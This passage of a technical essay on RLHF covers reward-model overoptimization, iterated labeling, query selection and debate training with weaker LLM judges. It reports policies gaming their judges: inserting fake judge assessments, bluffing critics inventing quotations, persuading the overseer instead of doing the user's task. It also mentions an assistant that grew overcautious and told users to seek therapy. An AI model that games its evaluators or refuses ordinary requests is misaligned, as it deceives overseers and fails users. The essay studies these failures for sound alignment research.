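For RLHF, $C$ only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting policy. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within $2R/\beta$ nats of the starting policy. DPO has no such limit because its loss constrains the policy only on the labeled answers, so its guarantee requires the starting policy to cover every answer that any allowed policy might give.

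Unlabeled answers can supply some of the missing constraint. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh answers from the current policy. For a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization policy, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The method needs no additional labels or reward model, but it still performed worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

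The theory keeps the reward model fixed and leaves new labels to future work, but the same reasoning suggests that relabeling in rounds should help. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact RLHF solution can make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as common as it was under the starting policy. A developer could instead train in four rounds with $\beta = 0.4$, each time starting from the latest policy and collecting labels on its answers. The policy could move just as far in total, but in each round an answer could become at most $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as common as it was among the newly labeled answers, so each reward model would have to extrapolate far less.

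### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to run such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labelers. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chooses the better answer in each pair.
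3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learns from the labels.
4. A policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps and then writes the answers for the next round.

The researchers repeated this for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. They varied which labels the reward model learned from, how they combined reward models from different rounds, and where policy training started.

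Pooling the labels from every round worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. An equal-sized sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with all three methods.

In the runs that used only the newest labels, the first and fourth reward models were each trained on 1,000 labels, and policies in both rounds started from the same initial policy. Yet the fourth reward model withstood optimization much better. The number of labels cannot explain this improvement, so it probably came from labeling newer answers. Pooling labels across rounds brought a further gain, but Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 labels collected entirely from the initial policy, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the larger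 number of labels.

The researchers tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far and averaging their weights into one model. Neither clearly improved on the simplest option, using the newest reward model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did much better and came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Restarting each round from the initial policy was safest. This discards the previous round's policy training but keeps its labels. When training continued from the latest policy instead, early overoptimization was hard to undo, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers blame a loss of variety in the policy's answers, since a better reward model can't reinforce good answers that the policy no longer writes.

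They also tried starting from a blend of weights. If $\theta$ stands for a policy's weights, the starting point for round $k$ was

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the previous round's training to keep. The blend improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarting from the initial policy, and it could not rescue the most overoptimized runs.

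Restarting may also help explain why old labels remain useful. A restarted policy first writes answers like those in the first round, then moves toward answers like those in later rounds, so the reward model has to be accurate on both. Pooling labels from all rounds also loses little coverage. If four rounds contribute equally, the newest answers are still a quarter of the pool, so the factor $C$ is at most four times as large as with the newest labels alone.

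Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth. At large KL divergences, the distribution of the reward model's scores still moved away from that of the gold scores.

Three rounds may not be the right number for a larger system. The models were tiny by current standards, each round added only 1,000 labels, and all the instructions came from one dataset. A more capable policy might expose new weaknesses in the reward model for many more rounds. Like the earlier gold-model experiments, the simulation included no overseer error.

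### New labels when the overseer makes mistakes

New labels bring the reward model closer to the overseer's judgments, which helps only where the overseer is right. In the earlier example, the reward model gave 4.5 to an answer that deserved a 2 because of a buried mistake. Labels from an overseer with a critic would push this score down, if the reward model can learn to recognize the mistake. An unaided overseer would give the answer a 5, so their labels would push the score up and make the training signal worse.

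A critic may therefore be more useful in later rounds, when the policy has had time to learn what overseers miss. The developer should also check that the critic still works on the policy's newer answers.

If the critic improves between rounds, pooling old and new labels trains the reward model on mistakes that the new critic would have exposed. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this problem. The developer could have overseers judge some old pairs again with the new critic. If many verdicts change on one kind of answer, it may be better to drop or relabel the old comparisons of that kind.

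### Updating the reward model after every label

Li and Yan analyze an extreme form of online labeling, in which the reward model and the policy change after each comparison. Their algorithm fits the reward model to all the labels so far and adds a bonus for reward functions under which some policy could do very well. This optimistic bonus makes the policy more likely to try answers whose quality is still uncertain.

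Fresh labels can be nearly useless if they compare the wrong answers. Suppose there are three answers, one good and two equally bad. A policy might produce only the two bad ones because the labels so far don't show how either compares with the good one. If overseers always compare two answers from the current policy, they keep comparing the bad answers with each other. Li and Yan prove that, in their example, one existing algorithm has at least a 16% chance of continuing this way for a number of labels that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

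Their algorithm instead compares one answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, which shows directly whether the latest change was an improvement. They prove that its total shortfall over $T$ labels grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\beta = 0.1$, collecting 100 times as many labels would reduce the bound on the average shortfall per label by a factor of about nine.

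The proof covers a small problem with a fixed list of possible answers and no prompts. Refitting a large reward model and policy after every label would be impractical, but a developer could use the same pairing in weekly rounds. How much the new labels help also depends on which of the policy's outputs overseers judge.

### Signs that a new round is due

A fixed weekly schedule is easy to staff, but a policy may need new labels sooner on some tasks than on others. The most direct way to test for this is to have overseers compare pairs of outputs from the current policy and check how often the reward model agrees with them. In the running example, comparing 200 pairs takes 67 hours and gives an estimate of accuracy, near 70%, to within about six percentage points. The developer can then add these labels to the next round's training data.

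A reward model's accuracy tends to fall as the policy improves, because good answers are harder to tell apart. A drop therefore does not always mean that the reward model is out of date. In the study by Bai and colleagues, a reward model trained on all the data was right on 74% of test pairs from the early models but only 67% of those from the weekly policies. A second overseer can judge some of the same pairs to show whether a drop comes from harder comparisons or an outdated reward model. If overseers agree with each other as often as before but the reward model agrees with them less, the reward model needs new labels.

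Bai and colleagues also used a test that requires no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. The two models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. Like an ensemble, the test misses errors that the models share, and each model learns from only half of the labels.

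Unusually high scores are another warning. In an earlier version of Anthropic's assistant, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the labeled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. The policy had begun to answer mildly sensitive questions too cautiously, for example by telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Comparing scores separately for each kind of question can show which kind needs new labels next.

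When these signs appear, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy, since overoptimized policies are hard to repair. Overseers should still label answers from the later version, because they reveal the reward model's mistakes. New labels cannot undo harm the policy has already done. If the reward model is still inaccurate on these answers after training on the new labels, it may be unable to detect what the overseers saw. A larger reward model, or one that receives the critic's comments as input, is more likely to help than another round of the same kind of labels.

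## Choosing which outputs the overseer should judge

Even with frequent labeling rounds, overseers see only a small share of what the policy writes, so the developer has to decide which outputs to show them. Picking pairs at random is easiest, but many random pairs teach the reward model nothing useful. For example, a policy asked whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative may answer "Positive." in one output and "Positive sentiment." in another. A label on this pair records only a preference about wording, while a label on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." shows which reading the overseer accepts.

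Both pairs come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). It tested how few labels a policy needs if an algorithm chooses the pairs well.

### Finding pairs that would teach the reward model something

Reward models can give an average prediction of 50% for a pair of answers whether or not they agree with each other. Suppose a developer trains 100 small reward models. If they all give the first answer a 50% chance of winning, they agree that the two answers are about equally good, and another label would change little. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but many of the models must be badly wrong, and a label helps show which. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

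Asghari and colleagues selected pairs by this variance while training a policy with 9 billion parameters. To avoid training 100 full reward models, they attached 100 small output heads to one large network. Each head combines a small trained network with another whose random weights never change, so the heads start out disagreeing and come together as labels accumulate. The additions make the reward model less than 5% larger. Training then repeats this cycle:

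1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the heads predict the overseer's choice for all 120 possible pairs. The overseer judges the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. The reward model and its heads learn from the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model, using answers to these 64 prompts and to 64 further prompts that nobody labels.

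In the last step, the policy learns from pairs of answers. The signal that makes an answer $y$ more or less likely is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ beats the other answer $y'$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. If $P$ is 70%, the signals without the nudge are +0.20 for the better answer and −0.20 for the worse one. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, chosen here for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

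Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches, possibly because making a sampled answer less likely can shift probability to answers that the policy has not sampled and the reward model has not scored. Returning to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also dealt with the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

### A tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

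With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. If this carried over to the running example, 6,700 hours of labeling would achieve the same result as 67,000. Query selection accounts for only part of this tenfold gain, because online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection goes five times beyond their data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. They fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

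$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340. The same curves imply almost no gain at 2,000 labels, which would be bad news for a developer who can afford only a few very expensive labels, although a fit is unreliable at that end too.

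The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It picked the preferred answer at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, so labels on close pairs were noisy. But the same simulator scored the finished policies, so the experiment contained no systematic overseer error. If a policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, its win rate would have risen.

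The researchers also tried to train the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. A reward model can score all 16 answers to a prompt, and it can also score answers to prompts that nobody labeled, so each label affects more of the training.

### A case where random selection did as well

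*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found that selecting pairs in online DPO did not reliably raise win rates over using random pairs, and it made each cycle of selecting, labeling and updating take about 20 times as long. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Selection did help a 2-billion-parameter model that was prone to collapse. In harmlessness training with two of the judges, this model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 and 12 points with random pairs but barely changed with selected ones.

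The selection rule differed greatly from the one in the Google DeepMind study. It first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The policy already separates these pairs clearly, so labels on them may have little to correct. There was also no separate reward model to improve. The result is a good reason to include a random baseline in any test of query selection, but it doesn't show that choosing pairs by disagreement fails.

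### What theory says about the number of queries

Theorists measure the cost of learning by sample complexity, the number of labels needed to come within a given distance of the best policy, or by regret, the total shortfall of the policies used along the way. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an answer. Their algorithm queries the pair whose difference in features the earlier comparisons cover worst. After $T$ labels, the final policy's shortfall is at most about

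$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels. The number $\kappa$ is $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ for the most lopsided comparison possible, where $p$ is the probability that the better answer wins. It is 4 if all answers are equally good, about 150 if the best leads the worst by five points, and about 22,000 if it leads by ten.

The bound shows how the number of labels scales, but it is far too loose for deciding how many to collect. The same paper's experiment used 4,096 features, for which $d^2\kappa$ is at least 67 million. In practice, a reward model trained on 6,400 selected labels reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for one trained the same way on randomly chosen labels.

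Comparing good answers with much weaker ones is an inefficient way to find out which good answer is better, because the good answers almost always win. Suppose two answers score 5 and 6, and overseers compare each with a weak answer that scores 0. The two good answers win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so overseers need about 4,000 comparisons to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If overseers compare the good answers with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons are enough.

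According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, this is why all earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Their algorithm regularly replaces the policy that supplies the second answer with a newer one, so the second answers improve along with the policy being trained. This reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial. Li and Yan prove that an algorithm that always takes the second answer from a fixed, poor starting policy can remain stuck for an exponentially long time.

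The results above cover the worst case. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give a bound that depends on the particular problem and prove that no algorithm can improve much on its main term. They also question the standard experimental design rules that many selection methods borrow, because those rules ignore the special structure of preference data.

The theory assumes that the overseer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward, so the overseer's mistakes are random. If the real overseer systematically favors confident answers, well-chosen queries let the reward model learn that bias from fewer labels. Query selection can therefore reduce the reward model's errors but not the overseer's.

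### Informative pairs are often hard to judge

With a Bradley–Terry overseer, labels on close pairs carry the most information. A label on a tie carries 2.4 times as much as one on a two-point lead and 38 times as much as one on a five-point lead. But real overseers make more mistakes when the difference is hard to see, and some are systematic. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people were also less accurate on the sentences where the AI model had low confidence.

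For the pair on which half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, a reliable overseer's choice of the first answer is nine times as likely under the first group's prediction as under the second's. If slips reverse 30% of the labels, the ratio falls to 1.9. If a hidden flaw makes the overseer choose wrongly most of the time, the labels favor the wrong heads. Random selection would include such pairs only as often as they occur, but uncertainty-based selection favors them and can fill the training data with the overseer's mistakes. Wu's experiments showed that reversed labels on close pairs can do considerable damage.

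Developers have responded to this problem in opposite ways. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that select pairs with a clear winner from methods that select ambiguous ones. In the *RLTHF* experiments, Xu and colleagues avoided ambiguous pairs when choosing which ones people should relabel. They expected AI labels on those pairs to be right only slightly more than half the time, but they also judged human labeling of them inefficient. The method reversed AI labels without human review where the reward model's scores most strongly contradicted them.

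Choosing pairs by disagreement between heads eases the problem, because heads can disagree even when one answer is clearly better. For example, an overseer can easily choose between "positive" and "Neutral." even if the heads cannot yet predict the choice. If every head predicts 50%, the heads agree and the answers may be equally good, so the developer can skip labeling that pair.

### Sending difficult pairs to a better overseer

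A developer can also keep the difficult pairs and give them to a more reliable overseer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this during policy training in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model compared two answers at a time, and they estimated its uncertainty from how far each pair lay from its training data. They used the reward model's judgments on familiar pairs and sent unfamiliar ones to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but stronger model.

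| Share of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The trained policies improved less. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, with 540 seconds for the most uncertain quarter of RewardBench compared with 361 for a random quarter.

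People may need different help on difficult items than on ordinary ones. On the low-confidence sentences that Jain and colleagues routed to people, quoted evidence worked better than the AI's verdict. A short debate, with one AI argument for each verdict, made no clear difference. In a later round with the evidence, the accuracy of the majority vote on these sentences reached 84.5%, up from 71.3% without help, although some raters had more practice by then.

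Checking only low-confidence outputs misses some mistakes. In *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a model solved each math or physics problem eight times, and the method treated its most common answer as correct. If no answer was clearly the most common, the method sent the problem to GPT-5, which saw the reference answers and stood in for a human expert. It also sent GPT-5 some problems that the model answered consistently but that looked unlike those the model had already solved correctly. By the fourth round, the model's most common answer was wrong on 83% to 87% of these. Selecting the least consistent problems from the same group found errors 70% to 74% of the time.

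An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 43.6% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 34.6% when GPT-5 judged randomly chosen pairs. Better selection of the pairs GPT-5 judged raised the score only to 36.4%, and the rest of the gain came from adding the model's own labels and new practice problems. With a stronger starting model, the full method beat random selection by only 1.3 points.

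A few expert labels can also have little effect on training when they are mixed with many cheap ones. Xu and colleagues prevented this in *RLTHF* by repeating each human label several times in the training data and leaving out doubtful AI labels. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% with these two steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

### A budget for quick and assisted labels

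The running example's 6,700 hours can pay for quick unaided labels, labels made with a critic, or a mixture. The comparison below rests on these invented figures:

- One pair in ten is hard, meaning that a hidden flaw makes one answer worse.
- A quick label takes 5 minutes. It is wrong 25% of the time on ordinary pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones.
- An assisted label takes 20 minutes. It is wrong 10% of the time on ordinary pairs and 20% of the time on hard ones.
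- In the mixed plan, the reward model flags 20% of pairs as uncertain, at no cost, and these include 80% of the hard ones. Flagged pairs get assisted labels and the rest get quick ones.
- Within each kind of pair, errors are random and every pair is equally informative, so the earlier factor $(1-2e)^2$ gives the value of a label.

| Plan | Pairs labeled | Value on ordinary pairs, in error-free labels | Hard pairs labeled correctly | Value on hard pairs, in error-free labels |
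|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick labels only | 80,000 | 18,000 | 40% | None: the labels favor the flawed answer |
| Assisted labels only | 20,000 | 11,500 | 80% | 720 |
| Assisted labels for flagged pairs | 50,000 | 13,100 | 72% | 970 |

Quick labels help most for the time they take on ordinary pairs, but they teach the reward model to prefer outputs with hidden flaws. The mixed plan corrects this, and it does better than assisting every label on both ordinary and hard pairs. Its advantage shrinks if flagged pairs take longer to judge. At 30 minutes per flagged pair, the two plans are about equal on ordinary pairs, and the mixed plan's lead on hard pairs falls from 34% to 18%.

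The result depends most on what share of the hard pairs the reward model flags. If it flags fewer than a quarter, most labels on those pairs are still wrong. It has to flag about 72% to match the fully assisted plan on them. This may be difficult, because a reward model trained on unaided labels can be confidently wrong about a buried mistake, with all its heads in agreement.

The developer can test this by having overseers judge 600 random pairs twice, first quickly and then with the critic. This would take 250 hours, or 4% of the budget. About 60 of the pairs would be hard, which is enough to estimate the share of hard pairs that the reward model flags, to within about ten percentage points.

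## Having the overseer judge every training output

If the overseer is a language model, the developer can have it judge every output and do without a reward model. The proxy reward is the overseer's judgment, so it can contain the overseer's errors but not a reward model's. Anything a critic shows the overseer can also affect the reward immediately, because no reward model has to learn to detect it from the answer alone. The overseer doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. When Lee and colleagues trained a chat assistant this way, the overseer and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained assistant's answers to the baseline's 66% of the time.

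Overseer error can still cause overoptimization by itself. Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers to a math problem are correct and that the judge scores each of them 0.9. Another 39% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.2. The last 1% are wrong but unusually persuasive and score 1.0. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives these results:

| Optimization | Correct answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Average reward |
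|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% | 0.63 |
| Light ($\beta = 0.1$) | 96% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Strong ($\beta = 0.02$) | 29% | 71% | 0.97 |

Light optimization mostly removes the ordinary wrong answers. Strong optimization then favors the persuasive ones, because they score slightly higher than correct answers.

Policies can quickly learn to exploit small judges. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on grade-school math against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The judge's prompt included the correct answer to every problem, so missing information cannot explain the failure. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that policies exploited frozen judges only on hard prompts. The policies also exploited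 one judge more often than they exploited the model it was built from, although the judge was more accurate.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, tested whether a critic can keep a judge reliable while a policy trains against it. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the problems resembled those in a high-school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers had the correct answer to every problem but used the answers only to measure the results.

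Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The solver reasons privately and then writes a visible solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

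If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both roles with different prompts, and each role gets about half of each training batch. According to the team's companion post to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

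The researchers compared this game with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the true one, which gave an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be written as

$$(a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

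Here $a$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Across all answers, $p$ is the share that are correct and $q$ is the share the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

A judge can be right about most answers and still be bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong answers is right 75% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient is only 0.08. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time, and its coefficient is 0.47.

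### How much the critic helped

Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to add text that posed as an assessment by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its answers contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and took unjustified shortcuts. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

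With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer. Accuracy reached a higher peak, leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

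The researchers express the gain as a share of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} = 45\%$$

This percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

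However, comparing peak performance understates the critic's practical value. A developer who needs an LLM judge lacks the true answers required to find the peak, and so may easily train past it. This would make the policy worse without the critic but do little harm with it.

The judge's weaknesses also seemed to carry over easily from one problem to another. When the policy trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. When it trained against the judge, with or without the critic, the gap was much smaller. The researchers suggest that the policy may be able to exploit a flaw in the judge on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a few badly judged prompts could change how the policy behaves on many others.

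### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

The critic, like the solver, is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it has the same incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. According to the companion post, the policy's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques longer than a set limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. However, a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that, with current models, players in debate training will end up exploiting the judge unless the developer restricts them somehow.

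Even with a word limit, the critic learned to criticize almost every solution. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely later, because it earned nothing when the judge accepted an answer. Some of its critiques found real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

Rewards overrode other instructions too. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. This is a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a habit learned in training.

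The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and an extra turn in which the solver answered the critique slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the standard judge with a critic. The extra turn did not help the standard judge in preliminary runs.

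The debates got worse under the weaker judge. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the solver resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations. The policy's first answers still improved, but a developer could not have used these critiques to explain what was wrong with a solution.

To test whether the critic could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers rewarded it for matching the true verdict, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge rarely changed its first assessment. In either case, a better critic would help only as far as the judge responded to its arguments.

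Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked one. The policy exploited this judge sooner than it exploited a judge that scored solutions separately, because the comparing judge's choices depended on more than correctness. This was a preliminary test without separate validation problems. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

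Debate also makes training slower and more expensive. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch improved the solver. In the running example, training on 500,000 solutions would also require training on about 500,000 critiques, which would double the judge's votes from four million to eight million.

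### When the critic won too often

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of a concurrent study that also trained a solver and a critic on math problems with a weaker judge. In that study, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the solver still became more accurate.

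Both things can happen at once because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose that 80% of the solver's answers are correct, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right 84% of the time. After the critic has learned to bluff, the judge accepts only 40% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are right 51% of the time. A correct answer is still 35 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training continues to favor correct answers, and the solver keeps improving until that difference disappears.

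The Google DeepMind researchers point to differences in the task and the models. The other study used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the easier problems in its dataset and judge most solutions correctly. That study limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words) to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and let the solver reason at greater length.

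These differences could matter because a critic has few real errors to find when most solutions are correct, so bluffing becomes its main way to win. Critique length is another possible cause. Google DeepMind's critic also dominated the game until the researchers limited it to 150 words, while the other study allowed up to 768 tokens per turn. That study's published results come from one random seed, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

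### Whether the critic has to learn as well

In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, frozen critics did no better than no critic at all, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Freezing the critic would otherwise be attractive, because training it causes much of the trouble.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result using best-of-n selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each of 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. It imitated training the solver by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, and training the critic by selecting the critiques that lowered those scores the most.

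On the coding questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, but when the judge also saw a critique, stronger selection raised it. Using the most damaging of ten critiques rather than a typical one made no measurable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

The two teams may disagree because they applied different amounts of optimization. Picking the best of ten solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats, and nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. A fixed critic may be good enough for that little optimization but fail after long training, when the solver has learned which errors the critic misses. Tests of debate without training, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cannot detect this problem.

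In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about questions on a long text. Judges answered more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win them. Training a single model to persuade the judges without an opponent did not improve their accuracy.

### Overseer error without reward-model error

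Experiments on math can measure overseer error because the true answer is known. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a way to observe both kinds of error on open-ended requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their overseer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one immediately. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the overseer score the results.

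The judges that scored immediately behaved like ordinary reward models. Policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from them, while the overseer's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the overseer's scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the overseer's scores also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of the policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to persuade the overseer that its answers deserved high marks. The small judge imitated the overseer so well that a trick learned against the judge also worked on the overseer.

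The judges' agreement with the overseer before training did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9.

Having gpt-oss-120b score every output directly would have prevented the first kind of failure but not the second, because it would only have removed the imitation that the policy exploited in the first. In the second, the overseer itself failed to detect the policy's trick, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt several times to target it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged creative writing in a public benchmark where the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

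More careful judging also takes more compute. The reasoning judges and the policy training each used 32 A100 graphics processors for about 120 hours. Judging answers in pairs took about six times as long, because each of the eight answers to a prompt had to be compared with the other seven.

The Google DeepMind team suspects that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Two options are to use a critic that keeps learning or to correct the judge on a small share of the outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy collapsed late in training with a language-model judge providing the reward, but putting the true answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

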